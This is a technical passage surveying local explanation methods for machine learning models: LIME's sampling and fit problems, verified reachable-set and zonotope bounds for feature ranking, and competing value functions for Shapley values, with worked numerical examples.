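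Stable scores can still come from meaningless inputs. Tabular LIME draws each column independently, so it can combine values that never occur together. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how often perturbed census records were impossible, for example because they contained a negative capital gain. Independent Gaussian noise produced impossible records in 72.86% of samples, and noise that preserved the correlations between columns did so in 73.20%. Many people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses. Noise makes each of these values negative half the time, so about three-quarters of their perturbed records will have at least one negative value.

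An analyst can catch such cases by writing down the rules and counting violations. Resampling real records near x avoids violations but also changes the scores. Across 250 census records, Burger found that changing the sampler altered the coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogate fitted new samples, so an analyst can't choose a sampler by good fit alone.

Even with realistic inputs, a linear surrogate may fit the model poorly. The analyst should check this by comparing the two on samples not used in the fit. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that sets samples aside for this.

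These samples also need to be close to x. Burger explained a small neural network at 50 inputs where it was almost undecided between two classes. Over the whole neighbourhood, the mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the linear model's was 0.0536. Within 0.3 of the input, it was 0.1094, a typical error of 0.33 in the probability. Only about 4% of the samples fall that close, so they barely affect the overall average.

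Burger also compares the surrogate with a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error / constant's squared error)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the constant. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the input.

A surrogate can closely match the model's output at an input and still have the wrong slopes. At (1, 0.5), the surrogate fitted to the whole unit square predicts 1.083 and the model outputs 1, but the surrogate's slopes are both 0.5 and the model's are both 0.

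One response to poor fit is to use a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) used splines, which join several linear pieces, and also changed the sampling. On five datasets, these changes reduced the root mean squared error by an average of 32% compared with existing local methods. However, a feature may no longer have a single slope to report.

Even a good fit applies only to the region it was fitted on. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that local approximations may mislead users who want to know about larger changes to the input.

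### Surrogates with guarantees

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, build guarantees into the fit. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and look for weights w such that at most k are non-zero and w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature, equals f(x) exactly. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. With k = 2, the explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

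The weights are judged by their relevance error, which is the average squared difference between the model's output at z and f(x), divided by 4, over all inputs z with w·z = w·x. In the running example, code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and let k = 1. Giving x1 a weight of 1 has a relevance error of zero, because the output is 1 whenever x1 is on.

Finding the weights with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which puts it well beyond exact solvers. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all inputs near x. They generate these inputs by flipping features independently, and a concentration σ controls how rare flips are. They prove that

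relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The surrogate's value is exactly f(x) when w·z = w·x, so both errors measure the same difference at those inputs. The relevance error averages this difference over those inputs alone, which can raise the average by a factor of at most one over their probability. That probability is at least the chance that none of the k features flips, which is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). For k = 4, the factor is at most 16 when each feature is equally likely to flip or stay the same (σ = 0), and at most 1.66 when σ = 2.

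The number of samples needed grows polynomially with k and the required precision, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. This assumes an exact solver for the fitting problem. A faster approximate algorithm has a weaker guarantee and needs more samples as σ grows. Neither guarantee helps much if no short linear function fits the model, because the fidelity error on the right-hand side is then large.

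In Koriche and colleagues' experiments, both algorithms consistently had lower relevance error than LIME. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its not having to match f(x) at the input it is explaining. The exact solver proved its answers optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest ones.

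## Bounding the output over a set of inputs

A local linear fit relies on samples, so it can miss what the model does between them. Reachable-set methods instead compute bounds on the output that hold for every input in a chosen set, even an infinite one. An analyst can then score a feature by letting it vary and measuring how far the output can move. Unlike LIME, these methods need the network's weights.

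### The reachable set

The reachable set of a network f for a set of inputs I contains every output the network produces on I:

O = {f(x) : x in I}

In the running example, min(1, x1 + x2), let x1 take any value from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 0.5. The sum then runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so the reachable set is the interval [0.5, 1].

In a larger network, an exact method has to cut the input set wherever a ReLU switches on or off, because the network is linear only within each piece. A layer of n ReLUs can cut one set into up to 2^n pieces, and the next layer can cut each of those again. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) varied a single pixel of a small colour photograph. When the pixel's colour values could change by up to 0.02, the exact reachable set had 42,931 pieces and took 49 seconds to compute. With changes of up to 0.10, it had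 2.7 million pieces and took 49 minutes.

Kopetzki and Günnemann tried a different exact method on a network with only four hidden ReLUs. It took about 15 milliseconds when the inputs could change by 0.01, but at 0.02 it hadn't finished after three days. Four ReLUs create at most 16 pieces, so the number of pieces can't explain the delay. They suspect the delay comes from describing each piece as an intersection of half-spaces.

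Proving even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so most methods approximate the set of reachable outputs. An over-approximation contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. An under-approximation contains only reachable outputs but may leave some out.

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Interval propagation passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. The lower limit of a weighted sum combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights, and the upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. In the running example, with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 = 0.5, the hidden sum 1 − x1 − x2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the ReLU's output in [0, 0.5] and f in [0.5, 1], which is the exact range of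 f.

Intervals become loose when several units depend on the same input. For non-negative inputs, this network computes the same function with two hidden units:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The first unit lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5]. Interval propagation subtracts these intervals as if the units could vary independently, which gives [0, 1.5]. An output of 0 would require the first unit at its minimum and the second at its maximum, but no value of x1 produces both. The bounds therefore depend on how the network computes the function, although the reachable set doesn't.

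A zonotope keeps track of such connections. It consists of a centre c and generators g1, …, gm, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1:

Z = {c + β1g1 + … + βmgm : −1 ≤ βi ≤ 1}

Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.5β, so the sums in the two units are 1 + 0.5β and 0.5β. Both contain the same β, so they rise and fall together. A linear layer multiplies the centre and generators by its weights and adds the bias to the centre, so it transforms a zonotope exactly.

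ReLU is harder. If a unit's sum is never negative, its values pass through unchanged, and if it is never positive, they all become zero. But if the sum z can have either sign, the result may bend and no longer be a zonotope. One standard solution is to enclose the bend in a slanted band. When z lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u / (u − l)

The thickness of the band becomes a new generator. In the two-unit network, λ is 0.5 and the output limits are [0.5, 1.25].

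Linear-bound methods such as CROWN, which Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) describe in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, work backwards from the output. They replace each ReLU that may switch with a straight line above or below it, until they have bounded the output by linear functions of the input. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the choice matters:

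| Method, applied to the two-unit network | Limits on f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 1.5] |
| One zonotope | [0.5, 1.25] |
| Linear bounds, lower line with slope 0 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds, lower line with slope 1 | [0.5, 1] |
| Exact reachable set | [0.5, 1] |

The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won that year's contest between verifiers.

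### Scoring features by the size of the output set

Kopetzki and Günnemann divide a zonotope into parts, one for each combination of ReLUs that are on and off. They enclose each part in a new zonotope by shrinking the original generators and moving the centre, and then set the switched-off units to zero. In the two-unit network, one part covers x1 ≤ 0.5 and gives outputs in [0.5, 1], and the other covers x1 ≥ 0.5 and gives exactly 1. Together, these outputs form the true reachable set.

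With more generators, the new zonotopes may be too large. In one of their examples, the zonotope has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5), so the second coordinate runs from −2.5 to 4.5. For the part where this coordinate is positive, their rule shrinks the second generator by a quarter. In the resulting zonotope, the coordinate still goes down to −1, which ReLU can't output.

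The under-approximation uses linear programming to fit a zonotope inside each part, again by scaling the generators. Repeating this at every layer gives a set of outputs, all of which the network can produce.

To score a feature, the method defines a box around the input in which that feature can move by a large amount δ in either direction and every other feature by only ε = 0.01. It then uses zonotopes to over-approximate the reachable set, meaning the outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box, and measures the size of this over-approximation. Each zonotope contributes the geometric mean of its widths across the outputs, up to a constant factor, and the score is the sum of these contributions.

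This measure can differ from the width of the output range. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. When x runs from −1 to 1, the outputs fill [0, 1], which has width 1. But the positive and negative halves of the input range each produce that whole interval, so adding the widths of their outputs gives 2.

Classifiers have a further problem. Suppose one feature moves the first logit by 4 and the second by 0.01, while another feature moves both by 0.5. The geometric means are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second feature ranks higher. Yet if it moves both logits up and down together, it has no effect on the probabilities. An analyst can avoid this by bounding the difference between two logits. For classes a and b, the lowest difference on a zonotope is

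ca − cb − Σ |gi,a − gi,b|

where ca and gi,a are the components of the centre and generator i for class a. Kopetzki and Günnemann use this formula to verify robustness. If the result is positive for every rival class b and every zonotope in an over-approximation, no input in the set can change the prediction from a.

They compared their feature ranking with integrated gradients and LIME on wine data with 13 features. Across the samples of one class of wine, their method ranked four different features first, one of them in about half the samples. Integrated gradients ranked three of those four first, and LIME ranked five features first. The data included no correct ranking to compare with, so the experiment shows that the methods differ but not which is most accurate.

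The wine network had one hidden layer of six units. The other classifiers and regression models had between 4 and 30 units per hidden layer, and images were first reduced to 30 features. In the worst case, the number of zonotopes doubles with every hidden unit, so a network with five layers of 30 units could need 2^150 zonotopes, or about 1.4 × 10^45.

For larger networks, both approximations cap the number of zonotopes. The over-approximation replaces zonotopes with boxes or merges them into boxes, and the under-approximation drops the smallest ones. Both remain valid but become less precise. Even so, they can reveal more than sampling. For an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, a billion sampled inputs gave ranges for the output pixels only about half as wide as those from the under-approximation with at most 1,000 zonotopes.

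### What happens when features vary one at a time

In the running example, let the chosen feature vary over [0, 1] and hold the other one exactly at its value:

| Input | Feature that varies | Outputs | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | x1 | [0.5, 1] | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | x2 | exactly 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | x1 | exactly 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | x2 | exactly 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | both | [0, 1] | 1 |

At (1, 1), either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so varying just one never changes it. Both features therefore score zero, although together they determine the output. LIME with four equally weighted masks gives each feature 0.5 here.

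Letting the other features move by 0.01 doesn't fix this. When x1 varies over [0, 1] and x2 over [0.99, 1], the lowest output is 0.99, so the width is only 0.01. The movement also adds to scores that should be zero. At (1, 0.5), x2 gets a score of 0.01 that comes entirely from x1. An analyst who wants the effect of one feature alone should set ε to zero.

Varying two features at a time would reveal the redundancy, but 100 features have 4,950 pairs, and redundancy among three features can go undetected unless all three vary together.

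### When the limits prove a ranking

Let wj be the true width of the output range when only feature j varies within its chosen range. An over-approximation gives an upper limit Uj ≥ wj, so no change to the feature within that range can move the output by more than Uj. An under-approximation gives a lower limit Lj ≤ wj, so some pair of values in that range produces outputs at least Lj apart.

Feature i provably has a larger effect than feature j if

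Li > Uj

Comparing upper limits on the width of the output's range doesn't prove which of two inputs matters more. In the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), interval propagation gives [0, 1.5] when x1 varies and [0, 2] when x2 varies. The upper limits of 1.5 and 2 rank x2 above x1, but the true widths are 0.5 and 0, which give the opposite order.

A zonotope gives bounds tight enough to answer the question. When x1 = 1 and x2 varies, the sums in the two units are 1 + x2 and x2. Neither is ever negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and their difference is exactly 1. The upper limit for x2 is therefore 0. Two runs of the network are enough to find a lower limit for x1: f(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and f(1, 0.5) = 1, so L1 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is greater than 0, x1 provably has the larger effect.

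Kopetzki and Günnemann ranked the wine features using only over-approximations, which don't prove the ranking. Their under-approximations could supply the missing lower limits on the output's width, but only if the analyst subtracts the lowest output from the highest. Adding up the sizes of the zonotopes doesn't give a valid lower limit because the sum can exceed the true width. For the absolute-value network, the sum is 2 and the true width is 1.

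If the bounds for two features are [0.3, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], the intervals overlap, so either feature could rank higher. The analyst can either tighten the bounds or report that the ranking is undecided. The same test works for the bounds that *Verified SHAP* puts on Shapley values.

Even a proved ranking holds only for the chosen input and ranges. The order may change, for example, if age can vary by 20 years instead of 10 and income by $5,000 instead of $10,000.

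### Holding one feature fixed while the rest vary

Fel and colleagues reverse the procedure. Their method, EVA, first lets all the features vary and then measures how much harder it becomes to change the prediction when one feature, or a group of features, stays fixed. The measure is the adversarial overlap, the largest amount by which any rival class's logit can exceed the predicted class's logit:

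AO(B) = max of [rival logit − predicted class's logit] over the set of inputs B

The score of feature j is AO(B) − AO(Bj), where Bj contains only the inputs in B that leave feature j unchanged.

Suppose the running example's output f is the logit of the predicted class, and the only other class has a constant logit of 0.75. If both features can vary over the unit square, the lowest value of f is 0 and the overlap is 0.75. At the input (1, 1), holding either feature at 1 keeps f at 1, so the overlap falls from 0.75 to −0.25 and each feature scores 1. The method therefore detects the redundancy between the features, which ranges computed by varying one feature at a time miss.

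Scoring a feature by how much the output range narrows when that feature is fixed has the opposite weakness to varying one feature at a time. It can give a score of zero to features that each change the output on their own. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), lowering either feature to 0 brings the output to 0. Fixing one doesn't narrow the range, because the other can still bring the output to 0, so both score zero. Varying them one at a time would give each a width of 1.

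Computing the exact overlap is usually too hard, so Fel and colleagues calculate an upper limit by subtracting the lower limit of the predicted class's logit from the highest upper limit among the rival logits. If the result is negative, no input in the set can change the prediction. The score is the difference between two of these upper limits, so it can be too high or too low. If the true overlaps are 1.0 and 0.4, the score should be 0.6, but upper limits of 1.2 and 1.1 give 0.1. As Fel and colleagues say, the calculation covers every perturbation in the set, but this doesn't prove that the features are in the right order. They do prove that EVA ranks the features needed for the closest adversarial change above the others, but the proof uses exact overlaps and assumes that there is only one such change.

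EVA was tested on 500 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One test removes the regions ranked most important first and measures how quickly the class score falls. Lower results are better. On MNIST, EVA's result was 0.089, compared with 0.185 for the best of eight other methods.

Tighter limits generally improved fidelity. On MNIST, replacing interval propagation with a combination of three bounding methods reduced the average upper limit on the overlap from 4.58 to 1.55 and raised a fidelity score from 0.222 to 0.428. But one intermediate method had tighter limits than interval propagation and slightly lower fidelity, at 0.209. On CIFAR-10, a version of EVA that only sampled perturbations scored 0.397 for fidelity, compared with 0.352 for the version with guaranteed limits, but took about 15 times as long.

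For a large image classifier, Fel and colleagues sampled perturbations to estimate the range of values in a late layer, then propagated that range through the remaining layers to bound the output. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the bounds from this version are no longer guaranteed to hold.

### A certificate against one chosen class

A driver-assistance system that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, therefore let the analyst name the class to guard against. Their method, ViTaX, takes an image of class y, a target class t and a maximum change ε:

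1. Rank the pixels by the size of the gradient of t's logit.
2. Let the first k pixels in the ranking change by up to ε, and hold the rest fixed.
3. Use reachable sets to check whether the lower limit of y's logit is above the upper limit of t's.
4. Find the largest k that passes, by binary search.

The explanation is the set A of the first k pixels. The certificate guarantees that t scores lower than y whenever each pixel in A changes by at most ε and the other pixels stay fixed.

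It doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, because a third class could still overtake y. Wang and colleagues offer an optional check on the other classes but didn't use it in their evaluation. A isn't a sufficient set either, because its pixels vary instead of being held fixed.

The certificate also depends on the ranking. In the running example at (1, 0.5), let f be the logit of y, let t have a constant logit of 0.75, and let ε = 0.4. Changing either feature alone leaves f at 1. Lowering both gives f(0.6, 0.1) = 0.7, which is below 0.75, so A can contain only one feature. The gradient of t's logit is zero for both features, so the ranking is arbitrary and A could be either {x1} or {x2}. Both certificates are true, but neither shows that its feature matters more.

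Wang and colleagues call A minimal and treat a smaller A as better, although the algorithm looks for the largest set that passes. The set A may be small because a few pixels pose most of the risk, or because the bounds on the output are loose. On a small digit classifier, an exact solver certified 130 pixels on average, while an approximate one certified only 111.

ViTaX is fast because it uses binary search. For an image with 784 pixels, it needs about 10 checks, while VeriX needs roughly one per pixel. ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit on average and VeriX took 700. On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds and VeriX took 1,536. The two methods solve different problems, though, since VeriX looks for pixels that are sufficient against every other class.

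Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on networks with up to 694,000 parameters, taking about a minute per image. For these they used CP-Star, a solver based on conformal prediction, which estimates limits from samples. According to the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the conformal method in the same software gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results for the larger networks are therefore weaker than the proofs for the smaller ones.

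### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition shows what sizes verifiers now attempt:

| Networks | Parameters | Effective input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

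The table lists networks from the competition, but verifiers didn't necessarily solve every problem on them. Parameter count doesn't fully measure difficulty, because some of the largest networks had only a few inputs that could vary.

An attribution needs many such calculations. To score an image divided into a 12 × 12 grid of patches, EVA would need 145 calculations, one with every patch free to vary and 144 that each hold one patch fixed. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 problem, and at that rate a single image would take about two days. Llama 2-7b, a language model on which researchers tested relevance propagation, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

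Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its calculations. A certificate that holds by a margin of 0.000001 may therefore fail for the software in use, so an analyst should report the margin with the certificate.

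## Choosing the game for Shapley values

Varying one feature at a time can give redundant features a score of zero, and fixing one at a time can do the same to features that would each change the output if varied alone. Shapley values handle both cases by measuring a feature's effect alongside every combination of the others. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), they give each feature 0.5 for both min(1, x1 + x2) and min(x1, x2).

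To compute Shapley values, the analyst treats the features as players in a cooperative game. A coalition is a set of features treated as present while the others are treated as absent, and a value function v assigns each coalition a number. Once v is fixed, four axioms determine each feature's score. But there are several ways to turn a model into a game, and they can give very different scores.

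### The average over orders

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features join in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

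In the running example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5), let absent features take their values from the baseline (0, 0). The coalition values are then v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 1.

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. Both pairs of scores are complete, but they differ because integrated gradients follows the diagonal from baseline to input, while Shapley values average over the paths that change one feature at a time. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the two methods by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For smooth functions, these totals approach integrated gradients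 as m grows. With three steps per feature, the running example already gives 0.675 and 0.325.

### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, states the four axioms for a game v:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to v of the full coalition minus v of the empty one.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of a coalition scores zero.
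- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

The axioms determine every feature's score. In a game whose value is c when all the features in some set R are present, and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives features outside R a score of zero. Symmetry gives the features in R equal scores, and efficiency makes each of these scores c/|R|. Every game is a sum of such games, plus a constant that affects no score, so additivity determines the scores in all other games.

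The amounts c are called dividends. In the running example, {1} has a dividend of 1 and {2} has a dividend of 0.5. The pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, because the features overlap. Splitting that −0.5 equally gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and feature 2 a value of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

These axioms do not determine how to choose the value function v. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, stress that no rule for dividing credit can correct a badly chosen value function. They consider efficiency the essential axiom for explaining models. Many rules besides the Shapley value satisfy it, including rules that give some orders of adding inputs more weight than others.

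Integrated gradients satisfies versions of all four axioms for functions of continuous features. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness of Shapley values, because integrated gradients also uses the model's outputs at points such as (0.5, 0.25), which the game leaves out. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore need further axioms to distinguish the two methods. Both satisfy affine scale invariance. Demand monotonicity requires that if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature must not lower its score. When this is added to the other axioms, only Shapley values with a baseline satisfies them all. When proportionality is added instead, only integrated gradients does. For (x1 + x2)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46.

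### Four ways to make a feature absent

Write xS for the input's values on the features in S, and X for a random record from the data. The common value functions are:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(xS, baseline values for the rest).
- Marginal, also called interventional: v(S) = average of f(xS, values of the rest in X). The absent features come from random records, whether or not they fit with xS.
- Conditional, also called observational: v(S) = average of f(X) given XS = xS. Only records that match the input on S count.
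- Causal: v(S) = average of f(X) given do(XS = xS). Someone sets the features in S in the real world, so any features they influence change too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) deals with the resulting scores.

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. The term "marginal" is ambiguous, because the analyst can draw the absent features together from one record or separately from several. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of x1 × x2 when the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately, so the scores at (1, 1) add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

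Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare marginal and conditional values on the duplicated coin flip from earlier, where X2 always equals X1 and the model is f(x1, x2) = x1. At the input (1, 1):

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
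| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional choice, x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, because X2 = 1 implies X1 = 1. A weaker correlation gives x2 less credit. By Rozenfeld's formula for linear models with standardised features, a correlation of 0.8 would give x1 a score of 0.6 and x2 a score of 0.4 at the same input.

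*RelShap* (2026) covers cases where one feature determines another but not the reverse, and it uses the dependency only in that direction. In its linear example, half of the derived feature's marginal score moves to the feature that determines it.

### The case for marginal values

Adding x2 to the empty coalition raises v from 0.5 to 1, so its conditional score of 0.25 is consistent with the dummy axiom. But Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms should apply to the model f, which ignores x2. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model uses a protected attribute. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores.

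A feature's conditional score can also fall when increasing the feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider 100x1 + x2 with three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1 but lowers the score of x2 from 16.1 to −7.9, because x2 = 1 means x1 might be 0. They also report that linearity fails, but this happens only because they leave unused features out of some of the games. When every game contains the same features, the scores in their example add up correctly.

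Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no other record in the data shares any of the input's feature values, the input's only exact match is itself. Estimating from exact matches then gives every non-empty coalition the value f(x), so all features get the same score whatever the model is. Smoothing the data helps, but the scores depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal choice on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that enter the model, which alone cause its output. Setting some of these numbers while the others keep their usual joint distribution gives exactly the marginal average, whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics.

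Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two features, conditional values are the average of the causal scores under two opposite assumptions, that x1 causes x2 and that x2 causes x1. However, each assumption corresponds to one order of adding the features, so the result nearly restates the Shapley formula. It is a reason not to interpret conditional values causally, but someone may only want to know what each feature reveals about the prediction.

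### The case for conditional values

Marginal values can depend on inputs that never occur, such as a licensed driver under 16. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a network is not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be erratic. Rozenfeld replies that this is a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can often reduce.

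But two models can make identical predictions on all real data and get different marginal scores. In the coin-flip example, f = x1 has marginal scores of (0.5, 0), while (x1 + x2)/2 has (0.25, 0.25). Their conditional scores are the same. Frye and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They took a network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 and fine-tuned it to depend less on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

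The two networks compute different functions, and a defender of marginal values can correctly say that the scores reflect this. But that doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still follow sex. Chen and colleagues note that the auditor could look for proxies in other ways, such as analysing correlations.

Frye and colleagues also tested marginal and conditional explanations on artificial data. Each record had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1, but in outliers the first five readings followed the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, and an explanation counted as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, because mixing values from different records had created new outliers. Conditional explanations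 were wrong far less often. The correct answer comes from how the data were made, so the test favours conditional values for explaining why a record is unusual but doesn't show that they describe the model's calculation better.

Another experiment supports the same reading. Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten.

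### Matching the game to the purpose

Most of this evidence fits Chen and colleagues' view that the choice depends on the application. But their two experiments are less independent of the scores' definitions than they look. In the loan test, they set the highest-scoring features to their averages and measured the change in the log-odds of default. For a linear model, the marginal score is βi(xi − μi), where βi is the feature's weight and μi its average, so it equals the change the test measures when that feature is set to its average.

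In the gene test, conditional values had the advantage when the model was a lasso, which tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, marginal values spread the credit too. An analyst who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

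Being "true to the data" doesn't make conditional scores easy to interpret either. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Carbohydrates raise blood glucose but have no connection with having diabetes, which 15% of patients have. Glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × (1 if diabetic) + noise

For a patient with a glucose level of 150, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if carbohydrate intake was 60, but only 21% if it was 110, because the larger breakfast accounts for much of the glucose reading. With an intake of 110, the conditional scores are about +0.42 for glucose and −0.36 for carbohydrates. Someone could take the negative score as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Carbohydrates are a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure example, and marginal values would also give them a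 negative score.

Martin and Haufe instead observe the feature being scored and set the others by intervention. Setting the glucose level cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. This method requires knowing the causal graph. It also does not satisfy completeness, because glucose keeps its +0.42 although the patient's probability is only 0.06 above average.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones to approximate them. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used packages now use the marginal value function. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, default to it. Packages such as shapr offer conditional estimators. Because both kinds of score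 are called "SHAP values", Sarpong and Commey want studies to report which value function they used.

### Objections to both choices

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values are suitable for measuring feature importance at all.

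One of their objections concerns which features to include. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips and the model be x1 × x2. At (1, 1), the conditional scores are 0.375 each. Adding x3, an exact copy of x2, raises the score of x1 to 0.417 and gives x2 and x3 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model and its predictions are the same, so two fairness audits could get different scores just because one listed the copy.

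In reply, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x3, the copy (x3) always scores zero. Kumar and colleagues expect the other scores to return to their original values, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. If the three allowed orders are equally likely, x1 still gets 0.417 and x2 gets 0.333. Kumar and colleagues see the need for causal knowledge as a serious limitation, whereas Rozenfeld sees the ability to include it as a strength. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the same restriction in genetics, adding a feature only after those that causally precede it.

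Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, which has no obvious meaning when a model isn't a sum. For a product of independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. At (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and both features score 0.5. The equal split makes sense in the game because neither feature changes the average output without the other, but it doesn't show which feature to change. The argument for additivity is that models often do contain sums. For example, a random forest averages its trees, so under additivity its scores are the average of the trees' scores.

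In their last group of objections, Kumar and colleagues draw on research into everyday explanation to argue that people ask why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative. Shapley values usually compare the output with an average that may not match any real case. Sundararajan and Najmi's baseline version can answer the more specific question. If a rejected applicant can't change their age, the analyst can give the baseline the same age, and all the credit then goes to other features.

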